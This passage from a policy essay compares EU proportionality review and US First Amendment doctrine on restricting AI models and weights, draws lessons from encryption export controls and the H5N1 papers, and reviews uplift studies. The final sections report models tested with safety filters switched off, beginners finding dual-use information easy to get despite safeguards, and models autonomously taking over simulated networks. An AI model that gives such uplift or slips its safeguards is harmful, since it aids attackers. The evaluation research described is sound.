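| Same | Plausible | 8 | 4 × 4 × 1/2 = 8 | 1: tie, so it stands |
| Software scans prompts and deletes all but suspicious ones | Not evidently false | 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 | 4 | 1: tie, so it stands |
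| Same | Plausible | 4 | 8 | 0.5: stands |

The government could therefore justify the duty either by finding better evidence or by making the scan less intrusive. Unlike Anderljung and Hazell's formula, Alexy's includes privacy from the start, but it measures the danger much more crudely. A hundred deaths and a million deaths both count as "serious", and chances of one in a thousand and one in a million might both count as "not evidently false".

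### Do the numbers only dress up a judgment?

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected that there are no rational standards for this kind of weighing, so judges do it arbitrarily or by habit. The German legal scholar Bernhard Schlink thought the weighing was ultimately subjective. *On Apples and Oranges* quotes a similar complaint from the American judge Antonin Scalia, who compared balancing to judging whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy.

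Writing the judgment as a sum can also make it look more exact than it is. La Torre raises the objection that lawyers do not argue mainly with numbers, and Riehm argues that the scale is not transparent and that the arithmetic is faulty. The scanning example supports the complaint about the scale. If a judge decided that automatic scanning was a serious interference instead of a moderate one, the third row would change from 1 to 2 and the duty would fail, but she could not use the formula to decide which label is right. The result also depends on the spacing of the scale. If the grades were 1, 2 and 3, and the reliability values were 1/3, 2/3 and 1, the third row would come to about 1.33, and the duty would again fail.

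Alexy agrees that the judgments have to come from outside the formula, but he says the same of ordinary legal logic. Suppose the law treats a treacherous killing as murder, and a man has killed someone who was asleep. Logic cannot settle whether killing a sleeping person is treacherous, but it does show that the court needs that premise and must defend it. Alexy thinks his formula does the same for balancing. The premises are not arbitrary just because nobody can measure them. The German court explained why "cripple" was worse than "born Murderer", and anyone who disagrees can answer its reasons.

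This is a good reply to Habermas, but it doesn't show why anyone should multiply. A judge could write that such a serious and certain intrusion needs better evidence than the government has offered, and readers would lose little without the calculation. The formula is most useful as a checklist, because a judge who follows it has to state how sure she is that scanning prevents attacks. That question is easy to skip when the feared attack is horrifying. The 2 in the first row does not mean that privacy matters twice as much as life.

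Habermas also worried that rights lose their force if judges may always weigh them against something else. Alexy tries to answer this in *Constitutional Rights, Balancing, and Rationality*, partly by arguing that the reasons needed to justify an interference grow very quickly as it gets worse, until hardly anything is enough. That protects people from extreme measures such as torture, but it gives them much less protection against automated scanning of their prompts.

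### How American courts review limits on speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from abridging freedom of speech. American judges usually put each law in a category, which determines the test they apply, instead of weighing the law from scratch.

A content-based law restricts speech because of its topic or message. It must pass strict scrutiny, which requires the law to be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. A content-neutral law regulates something like the time or place of speech. It faces only intermediate scrutiny, so it must be substantially related to an important government interest. In an example from *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a ban on showing cannabis in public service announcements would be content-based, while a ban on televising any such announcements after 10 p.m. would be content-neutral.

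Laws rarely survive strict scrutiny, and they can fail intermediate scrutiny too. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) explain in *Intentionally Unintentional* that under intermediate scrutiny the government must show that the harms are real and that the law will reduce them directly and materially. The law must also leave people ample other ways to communicate, but it need not be the least restrictive measure.

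A law is not content-neutral just because legislators want to prevent harm, as AEI's *Denying Everyone’s Access to Lawful Speech to Protect a Vulnerable Few* points out in discussing a case that Arkansas lost. A law against chatbots explaining how to break into a network would therefore probably be content-based, since an official would have to read the explanation to know whether it was illegal. The same is true of a California law that will forbid companion chatbots to give minors excessive praise. FIRE's *California’s new chatbot law has a free speech problem* also objects that developers can't tell how much praise is excessive.

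Some speech has no protection. AEI's *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability* lists defamation, incitement, true threats and obscenity. A general explanation of a software flaw falls into none of these categories.

Courts are most suspicious of prior restraints, which stop people from speaking instead of punishing them afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". In 1979 a lower court did stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after another paper published the information.

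Licensing is a milder form of prior restraint. Mark and Scher say that a licensing scheme for speech can survive if it has clear standards, quick decisions and a right to go to court, and if the government has to justify each refusal. They treat a rule requiring approval before an AI model's release as a scheme of this kind. An order keeping AI research secret would have to meet Stewart's much stricter standard.

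Mark and Scher also think the government could meet strict scrutiny for the most dangerous models. In 2010 the Supreme Court let the government forbid a charity from teaching conflict resolution to two groups on its list of terrorist organisations, without proof that either was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher argue that publishing a dangerous model would likewise give terrorists useful support. But the charity knew whom it was teaching, and the court stressed that the law did not stop people from speaking independently. A developer who posts a model for everyone is not working with any terrorist group, so the precedent supports their argument less than they suggest.

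### Which parts of an AI system are speech?

These tests apply only if the law restricts speech. If a model's weights are machine parts and not speech, the government needs only a rational reason to ban their publication.

Engineers write the algorithms that train and run a model, and other engineers can read them. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects these algorithms, partly because of 1990s rulings, such as the Bernstein case, on encryption software. They think a model's weights are different because nobody can read the billions of numbers and find an idea in them.

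*There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that weights function mainly as instructions to a machine. Publishing them does convey information about the model, but Rozenshtein responds with an analogy from the legal scholar Orin Kerr. Handing someone a new padlock may be the best way to explain how it works, but that doesn't make the padlock speech. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) likewise classifies releasing weights as conduct.

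In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, Paradis (2024) takes nearly the opposite view. He thinks most algorithms are instructions for doing something, which courts protect less, but that a language model's weights represent a body of human writing that the developer selected. He compares the weights to a digital photograph, which is speech even though it is a list of numbers that nobody can read without software. He adds that a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that presenting a curated collection of other people's speech is expressive, and Paradis sees no principled reason to treat the curation of training data differently. He limits the argument to language models, so it would not cover a model that predicts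 how proteins fold.

The comparison with photographs is doubtful. Software that decodes a photograph shows the picture the photographer took, but software that runs a model produces whatever the user requests, perhaps including attack code that the developer tried to prevent. Paradis's point about selection is stronger, but it applies better to a model's politics than to its skill at breaking into computers, and the two are hard to treat separately because they are in the same file.

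A court could decide how strictly to review a ban on model weights by looking at why the government imposed it. Atkinson and colleagues describe a 2022 case about software for getting around copyright locks, in which the government admitted that readable code was expressive. The appeals court still applied only intermediate scrutiny, because the law targeted what the code did. Under that approach, a ban imposed because the model could break into hospital computers might face intermediate scrutiny, even if Paradis were right that weights are speech. A ban imposed because the model criticised the president should face strict scrutiny.

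The dispute about outputs is partly about whose rights are at stake. In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) concludes that people have a right to read what a chatbot writes, whether or not the chatbot has rights of its own. The paper cites a 1965 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made people send in a postcard before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The court relied on the rights of the American who wanted to read it. The paper also argues that the government may not get around readers' rights by putting pressure on the company. In 1959 the court held that a state could not make a bookseller answerable for every book in his shop, because he would stock fewer books and his customers would suffer. Barthold also argues that developers exercise editorial control when they choose training data and set a model's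 limits.

Atkinson and colleagues reply that speech needs a speaker who means to communicate something. They argue that a language model predicts likely word fragments without intending to communicate anything. If its output is not speech, users have no right to receive it as speech. They confine this argument to general-purpose models and accept that an output may be speech if the developer directed the model to produce it. They also warn that protecting outputs as speech would make it much harder to regulate AI companies.

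The old cases do not settle whether people have a right to receive words that nobody meant, because the propagandists in the 1965 case meant every word. Mark and Scher avoid the problem by treating the user as the speaker. If a tenant uses a chatbot to write a complaint to her landlord, the complaint is hers. This works well for letters but less well for questions. A woman who asks a chatbot how to find tracking software on her phone wants to learn something rather than tell anyone anything, and Barthold better explains why the government should not lightly stop her.

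A federal court in 2025 was one of the first to consider whether a chatbot's output is speech. A mother had sued Character.AI after her son killed himself following conversations with its chatbot. The judge let the lawsuit continue and wrote that the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the judge's view.

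### Rulings in 2026

Courts found AI-made political images, which people chose to publish, easier to judge. In January a federal judge struck down Hawaii's law on election deepfakes. According to Bloomberg Government's *Hawaii Deepfake Election Law is Unconstitutional, Court Says* (2026), she found that the law discriminated by content and speaker and restricted protected political speech.

Montana has a similar law. *Federal Judge Blocks Montana's AI Campaign Ad Law* (Lutey, 2026) reports that nobody may sponsor a deepfake of a candidate in the 60 days before voting starts unless the advert discloses the fakery. A political committee challenged the law after its leaflets drew complaints and while it had new ones ready, including a picture of a Democratic legislator as a country-western pickpocket. In September Judge Susan Watters ruled that the committee was likely to succeed. According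 to the Idaho State Journal's *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*, she objected that the law treated equally deceptive images differently depending on whether they attacked a candidate or made one look good. A legislature could fix that by covering flattering fakes too, though the law would still be content-based. Watters protected only the committee and its treasurer, so Montana can still enforce the law against everyone else.

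California did better in two cases that were not about deepfakes. Davila (2026), in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, refused to suspend the state's limits on personalised social media feeds for children while TikTok, Meta and YouTube challenge them. Techdirt (2026), in *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment*, objects that the ruling protects a platform's decision to block a post but not its decision to recommend one. If other courts follow the ruling, developers may find it harder to argue that everything their algorithms select is editorial judgment.

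The AI company xAI also failed to temporarily block a California law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data. But Lawfare reports that the judge reviewed the law more closely than courts usually review disclosure rules, and saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. None of these four rulings decided whether a government may forbid publishing a model's weights.

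### The right to compute

Some American states have tried to protect computing without waiting for the courts to decide what counts as speech. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) was the first such law. It covers government actions that restrict people's ability to own or use "computational resources" for lawful purposes and that infringe their rights to property and free expression. These resources include hardware, software, algorithms and machine learning. The restrictions must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. Because the act relies on property rights as well as free expression, someone who owns a copy of a model can invoke it without proving that the weights are speech.

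The act's test is close to strict scrutiny. An interest counts as compelling only if the government cannot achieve it by less restrictive means. Examples in the act include action against fraud and protecting people from someone who knowingly distributes harmful deepfakes. A town that wanted to ban residents from running a model capable of hacking at home would have to show that the ban was needed to protect the public and that no less restrictive measure would work.

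The act has large gaps, and in practice it mostly restrains cities, counties and state agencies. It protects owning and using computing tools, so it would more clearly help a hobbyist who keeps a model on her computer than a company that wants to publish one. It binds only state and local government, so it would not have affected the federal export order of June 2026. One legislature also cannot normally bind the next, so a later Montana law against particular models would probably prevail unless the courts agreed that the right to compute comes from the state constitution.

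Supporters sometimes describe the right-to-compute law as stricter on companies than it is. The Mackinac Center's *Right to compute moves forward in other states* says the law requires a shutdown mechanism for AI systems. The enacted text requires only a risk management policy where an AI system controls critical infrastructure, and the operator can write that policy after the system is running.

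Bills in other states resemble a model *Right to Compute Act* from ALEC, a conservative group that drafts legislation for state lawmakers. Ohio and South Carolina were considering such bills in March 2026. New Hampshire's did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026). Critics mainly worry about data centres. In Truthout's *As Cities Try to Regulate Data Centers, More States Work to Block*, the lawyer Leslie Zellers argues that these bills take decisions away from the people who will live with the noise and pollution. Montana's act lets governments address nuisances that data centres cause, but only if the measures they take pass the same demanding test.

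### One ban under both systems

Suppose a national law forbids anyone to publish the weights of a model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance. Developers may still offer such a model through their own servers to customers they have checked. A university team wants to publish one so that hospitals can test their networks without showing those networks to an outside company.

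Under the EU Charter, a team challenging a ban on publishing model weights would not have to prove that weights are speech, because the Charter also protects scientific research. Security is a legitimate aim, and the ban is suitable if it keeps the model from at least some attackers. On necessity, the team could propose giving defenders the model first and publishing it six months later. The government might answer that many hospitals take longer than that to install patches, and that some of their equipment never gets any.

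If the court reached the balancing stage, it might rate the interference as moderate (2), because researchers and hospitals can still use the model through a server, and as certain (1). Attacks on hospitals would be a serious harm (4), and the claim that the ban would prevent some of them is plausible (1/2). If both principles have the same abstract weight, the result is 2 ÷ 2, or 1, and the ban stands. If people can already download an equally capable model from abroad, the claim that the ban prevents attacks may be at best "not evidently false" (1/4). The result is then 2 ÷ 1, or 2, and the ban fails.

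In the United States, the team would first have to establish that publishing weights is speech. If the court agreed with Rozenshtein that it is not, the ban would almost certainly survive, even if it did little good. Rozenshtein accepts that limits on weights could violate users' rights if they stopped people from using a model at all, but he notes that most people use models through a company's servers, which this ban allows. A hospital whose security rules forbid connecting its network to outside servers could not use a model that way.

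If the court thought weights were speech but that the law was aimed at what the weights do, it would apply intermediate scrutiny. It would apply strict scrutiny if it accepted Paradis's whole argument. No court has decided such a case, so the table gives only likely results.

| Situation | EU proportionality | US: weights are not speech | US: intermediate scrutiny | US: strict scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
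| No comparable model is available | Ban probably stands | Stands | Probably stands | Uncertain |
| People can already download a comparable model | Probably fails | Stands | Could fail | Probably fails |
| A six-month delay would protect people equally well | Fails | Stands | Probably stands | Fails |

An American government could have more freedom to restrict AI than a European one, or much less, depending on how the court classifies a file of numbers. A European court would spend less time on classification and more on whether the ban works and how much it burdens people. That seems a better use of a judge's time, but it makes the outcome harder to predict, because the evidence about a new model is usually poor and two judges may disagree about how serious the same interference is.

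If the law allowed publication of model weights only with an agency's approval, an American court that treated weights as speech would probably also require the procedural safeguards that apply to licensing speech. Under those safeguards, the agency could not delay its decision on a team's application indefinitely.

A court would also have to decide whether the ban stays in force while the case continues. If a judge suspended the ban, the team could publish the model immediately, and the government could not get the copies back even if it won on appeal. If the judge left the ban in place, the team might win two years later, when attackers had better models and the hospitals no longer needed this one. A legislature could reduce both risks by requiring courts to decide such cases within weeks.

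## Earlier restrictions on encryption and pathogen research

Encryption and pathogen research are both dual-use, so past disputes over restricting them offer some evidence of how a restriction on AI might turn out. In 1995 Daniel Bernstein sued the US government over rules that stopped him from publishing an encryption program he had written as a mathematics student at Berkeley. The case stayed open until 2003, by which time the government had dropped most of those rules. A dispute in 2011 and 2012 over two papers on bird flu experiments took only months and also ended in publication. Since then, the US government has moved towards refusing to fund such experiments.

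### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Governments and armies long kept the subject to themselves, but by the early 1990s universities and businesses were working on it too. US law still treated encryption software as a munition, and exporting it required a licence. Officials feared losing access to other people's messages. In a declaration quoted in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a State Department official warned that encryption could hide the communications of foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers.

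Americans could use any encryption at home, so the rules mostly affected what companies sold abroad. Companies could generally get permission to export mass-market programs only if the keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, took eight days to find the key to a message encrypted with the export version of the Netscape browser, by trying possible values on computers he had access to. The limit left foreign shoppers with weak protection, and it didn't prevent terrorists from using stronger programs written outside the United States.

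In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip as a compromise. Telephones containing the chip would encrypt calls strongly, but two government agencies would each hold half of a key to every chip, and police with legal authority could combine the halves. The scheme was voluntary, so criminals could avoid it, and foreign customers had little reason to buy a phone whose calls the US government could decrypt. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could make the chip encrypt a call without giving police a usable means of decrypting it. Few people bought the phones, and the government abandoned the chip.

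### Bernstein's four pages of code

Bernstein had noticed that the export rules covered encryption software but not one-way hash functions, which turn data into a short fingerprint that nobody can feasibly turn back into the original data. He thought the distinction was absurd, because a programmer could easily build encryption out of a hash function. His program, Snuffle, showed how in fewer than four printed pages. It left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything until someone added one.

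The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish the code, a set of instructions in English, and even his academic paper. It dropped the requirement for the paper after he sued. In 1996 the Commerce Department took over the licensing and kept similar rules. Posting code on the internet counted as exporting it if foreigners could reach it. A printed book of code was exempt, but the same code on a floppy disk was not. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They could also refer an application to the President, who had no deadline for deciding, and the applicant could not appeal to a court.

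Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled for Bernstein in 1997 and barred the government from enforcing the rules against anyone publishing his program, Snuffle. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, she suspended that order two weeks later while the government appealed. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld her decision two to one. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, as mathematicians use equations, and that a licensing scheme with no clear standards, firm deadlines or judicial review was an unlawful prior restraint. They stressed that their ruling did not protect all software. The government had not argued that publishing Snuffle would directly and immediately endanger national security.

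The dissenting judge, Thomas Nelson, accepted that Bernstein used code to discuss ideas. But he thought exporting encryption code was more like exporting a tool than making a speech, because most people who want the code want to encrypt something.

In September 1999 the court withdrew the panel's opinion and ordered a rehearing before more judges, according to the IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*. Before the rehearing could take place, the government announced new rules that, from January 2000, let people publish encryption source code without a licence if they notified the government. Bernstein was still challenging these rules in 2002, and a judge dismissed the case the following year after government lawyers said they would not enforce several of them. Rozenshtein mistakenly writes that the government settled with Bernstein after announcing the rules. Other courts have still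 borrowed the panel's reasoning. In 2000, for example, a different appeals court held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code.

### Why privacy and commerce won

No binding judgment forced the government to relax the rules, so litigation can be only part of the explanation. Online shops needed encryption to protect card numbers, and American software companies were losing customers to foreign competitors. The export rules exempted most software that was already available from foreign sources, but not encryption. The rules therefore hurt American sellers without keeping encryption from foreign buyers.

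An unusually large number of people also had a reason to want the privacy that encryption offered, including anyone who used a bank. The panel's majority observed that criminals and neighbours, as well as governments, could intercept emails and phone calls, and that encryption might restore some of the privacy people had lost. The majority left open whether limiting encryption violated a right to privacy. Encryption software hid some crimes but prevented others, so protecting privacy also partly served security, which made the controls much harder to defend.

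Some of what officials feared did happen. Criminals use encryption to hide from the police, and extortionists use it to lock hospitals out of their own files. But police have found other ways to get evidence. In 2020 French and Dutch investigators broke into EncroChat, an encrypted phone service popular with drug traffickers, and the messages led to thousands of arrests. The export controls also did damage after they ended. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using the old export-strength encryption, which programmers had never removed. Nobody knows how many crimes encryption has hidden or prevented, so relaxing the controls looks like a good decision mostly because the benefits are widespread and the alternative worked badly.

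### Two papers on bird flu

By January 2012 the H5N1 bird flu virus had killed 340 of the 577 people with confirmed infections, according to figures cited in *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*. The virologist Peter Palese thought this exaggerated the danger, because people with mild infections rarely got tested. Others defended estimated death rates of 30 to 80 per cent. The virus did not spread easily between people, but if a more transmissible version infected a billion people, a death rate of even 1 per cent would mean ten million deaths.

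In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a model for people. They wanted to know whether such a virus could arise naturally. When they submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*, US officials consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which recommended publishing the main findings without the details that would let someone repeat the work. The board had no legal power to make the journals comply (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*).

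At a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. The board met again in March to consider revised manuscripts and new information, some of it secret. The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12-to-6 vote to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after further revision.

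The majority had decided that the papers would not immediately enable anyone to make a highly lethal virus that spread through the air. They thought the findings could help health agencies recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses, and that withholding them could damage the international cooperation that flu surveillance depends on. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would help someone misuse the work in the near term. They also doubted its benefits, since wild viruses might evolve differently and existing surveillance was too slow to catch a transmissible strain before it spread.

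Another reason, according to board member Ken Berns in *One Study, Two Paths*, was that no good international system existed for passing the missing details to people who needed them, and no agency was willing to run one. Redaction was unnecessary if the papers were less dangerous than they had seemed. But if Berns is right that it was also unworkable, the board might have had to choose between recommending publication of a more dangerous paper and withholding it even from health agencies. The board called for a secure way to share such information, which suggests it expected to face the problem again.

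Unlike the American board, the Dutch government used a legal power to make Fouchier get an export licence before he sent his revised paper abroad. It granted the licence in April 2012. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

### Control through research funding

From 2012 the US government concentrated on deciding which experiments to fund, so that it would not have to judge finished papers. A policy issued in March 2012 required agencies to review research on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins if it might, for example, make them more harmful. A 2013 framework for H5N1 research added stricter conditions. Epstein considers the most important to be that the altered virus could also arise naturally. If it could not, the experiment might create the threat it was supposed to help people prepare for.

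In 2014, after accidents with anthrax and flu in government laboratories, the US government suspended funding for some research that could make flu and certain coronaviruses more dangerous. The health department lifted its part of the pause in 2017 and set up a new review process, which handled only four projects over the next seven years. Reviewers approved two with changes, allowed only the less risky part of a third, and rejected the fourth. When researchers surveyed biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said their institutions did work that might create pathogens of the kind the review covered. As Epstein observes, either many of them misunderstood the definition or most of the research was not being reviewed.

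Covid-19 made the subject much more political, because some people suspected that the virus came from a laboratory in Wuhan. Epstein finds no definitive evidence either way. A broader policy was due to take effect in May 2025, but that month President Trump ordered a replacement and suspended funding for potentially dangerous experiments in the meantime.

The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, came out in July 2026. It prohibits federal funding for experiments that are likely to make a pathogen more dangerous in any of seven ways and could seriously harm society. A borderline project can go ahead only if an independent body finds that it falls outside the prohibition. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The policy only encourages laboratories that take no federal money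 to follow the rules, because the government would need new legislation or regulations to stop privately funded work.

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) objects that the prohibited categories are so broad that the policy will weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson welcomes the policy. He argues in *The Fauci factor* (2026) that nobody weighed the risks of the bird flu experiments beforehand and that their promised benefits never came, since the next pandemic was a coronavirus. Judging the experiments by the next pandemic is harsh, because research on one virus can be useful without predicting which virus will spread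 next. But he is right that supporters should have weighed the benefits against the risks before the work began.

### Five points of comparison

| | Encryption | Bird flu research |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of the worst case | Spies or police miss a military plan or a terrorist plot | A pandemic kills millions |
| Availability elsewhere | High: foreign programmers wrote their own | Lower: the techniques were familiar, but the results were new and few laboratories could safely do the work |
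| Value of open use | High for almost everyone who uses a phone or a bank | Concentrated in health agencies, vaccine makers and other researchers, and disputed |
| Possibility of defence | Police can search devices, recruit informants or hack suspects | Surveillance and vaccines help, but may come too late |
| Enforceability | Poor once code is online | Poor for a finished paper, better for work the government pays for |

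The case for restricting the bird flu research is stronger than the case for restricting Bernstein's code on the first four points. The two cases are closer on the fifth than they look. Officials had little success controlling either the code or the bird flu papers, because both were text that many people had good reasons to read. They had more control over experiments, which need money, trained staff and secure laboratories. A government that wants to prevent a dangerous experiment should therefore act before the results are written up.

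Severity alone does not determine whether a restriction is justified. The board's majority knew that a pandemic could kill millions, but they also considered marginal risk, or how much these particular papers would help someone cause a pandemic.

### Where an AI model resembles each

Published model weights are as hard to withdraw as Bernstein's code. Restricting a model that people can already get elsewhere could repeat the mistake of the 40-bit limit by leaving law-abiding users with a weaker tool than criminals have.

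AI models resemble encryption less in what they do. Encryption mainly protects the person who uses it. It may help a thief hide his messages, but he still has to steal. A model that breaks into computers can carry out part of the crime itself. The success of open encryption is therefore better evidence for releasing a model that repairs software than for releasing one that attacks it. Judge Nelson's description of code as a tool also fits a working model better than it fitted Snuffle, which could not encrypt anything in the form Bernstein wrote.

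Before release, an advanced model is more like a dangerous material. Few organisations can afford to make one, and they can keep it under guard. Mark and Scher draw a similar comparison with nuclear weapons, where much of the science was public but building a bomb took an enormous industrial effort. The comparison fails once a model is released or stolen, because anyone who has the model can copy it for others, which they can't do with uranium. Running a model also takes far less computing power than training it.

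A biology model resembles both code and pathogens. It produces text, but someone still has to make anything dangerous it designs in a laboratory. The 2026 policy treats these steps differently. It allows purely computational research, including the design of new pathogens, unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person on a list of concern, but it covers federally funded plans to make what was designed. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the administration chose to monitor AI in biology rather than ban funding for it.

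This approach relies on the physical step remaining difficult. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, calls companies that make DNA to order the last checkpoint before a dangerous molecule exists. From October 2026, a federal standard required these companies to look for sequences that could do harm, even ones that do not resemble anything on a government list. Eleven days before the change, the government had not issued the guidance it had promised on how to do this. If suppliers can screen orders well, there is less reason to restrict the model. A hacking model has no equivalent supplier to screen its output, because the attack code it writes may be ready to run.

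A model can also help someone who could not use a scientific paper. The bird flu papers were useful mainly to trained virologists, but a person who does not understand a model's first answer can ask it to explain. The board's question about whether the papers were immediately enabling is also worth asking about a model, though the answer may differ for beginners and experts.

The condition that an altered virus could arise naturally may also apply to AI. Training a model to attack hospital networks so that defenders can prepare makes sense if attackers are likely to have a similar model soon. It makes much less sense if nobody else would have built one, because the project would then have created the threat that defenders were preparing for.

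Two cases cannot show which of the five points matters most, because encryption and bird flu research differ on several of them at once, or what would have happened under the opposite decision. Nobody is known to have used the bird flu papers in an attack, but that would probably be true even if the risk had been one in a hundred. AI models also improve every few months, unlike the technology in either case, so a restriction on a model may become useless or unnecessary before anyone has had time to study its effects.

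A different choice of cases could also make secrecy look more effective. Mark and Scher recount that in 1940 physicists outside Germany withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made their own measurement, got it wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. The secret was worth keeping because few laboratories could do the measurement and the war ended five years later. If a developer's competitors are six months behind, withholding a model may gain defenders only about six months.

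## Experiments on help to wrongdoers and cost to lawful users

The board that reviewed the bird flu papers had to guess how much the papers would help someone make a dangerous virus. Researchers can test part of this for an AI model. They give one group of people the model and another group only the internet, then set both groups the same task. The model's uplift is how much better the first group does. Other experiments measure how often a model's safeguards block lawful requests. A government needs both measurements to judge whether a restriction is worth having.

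### Beginners in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment, run in the summer of 2025, on whether AI helps beginners do the laboratory work involved in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used a virus common in gene therapy that causes no known disease. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and the other 76 to use only the internet. Both groups could work for four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks.

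Participants had safety training and a four-hour general course on using AI, but nobody taught them the laboratory methods. They were given a list of goals and a fully equipped laboratory, and had to work out the steps and choose the materials themselves. The AI group used leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

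The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) did so. With so few successes, the result is compatible with AI cutting a beginner's chances by about three-quarters or multiplying them by 2.6.

AI seemed to help more with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 80 and 63 per cent, which was a statistically significant difference. The AI group also got further through the procedures, with more people than in the internet group completing each step for 21 of the 22 steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled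 all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a comparison planned in advance.

The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and beginners would have had trouble noticing these mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like and how to handle them.

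Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success. Participants also did not have to find a laboratory, buy the materials or join the separate tasks into one project, as a criminal would. But a criminal could work more than four hours a day and ask a friend for help. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board, but had no authority over its design.

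### Better answers on a screen

Experiments on written and computer-based biology have found much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 beginners difficult problems from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Experts had attempted four of the sets without AI, and the beginners with AI outscored them on three.

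The models alone often did better than the beginners using them, so the beginners were not getting all the help they could have. About 90 per cent of the beginners reported little difficulty getting information relevant to dual-use work, despite the models' safeguards. Zhang and colleagues also describe earlier trials by Anthropic, in which AI noticeably helped beginners with tasks related to acquiring biological weapons. Those results contributed to the company's decision in 2025 to put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4. Zhang and colleagues say that earlier uplift studies had very few participants, in some cases only eight to ten.

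Both sets of results can be true. A beginner with AI may correctly explain why an experiment failed and still contaminate the cells when he tries to repeat it. If most beginners are held back by a lack of practical skill, the case for controlling laboratories and DNA suppliers instead of chatbots is stronger. That case is weaker for trained biologists, who already have the skill and may lack only a good plan. Neither study tested how much AI would help them.

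### Simulated break-ins

Attacking a computer network takes no laboratory skill, so a simulation can come closer to the real activity. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated company networks and tells a model to take control of them without human help. One network, The Last Ones, represents a small company with weak defences and takes 32 steps to complete. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, from Digital Watch, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second.

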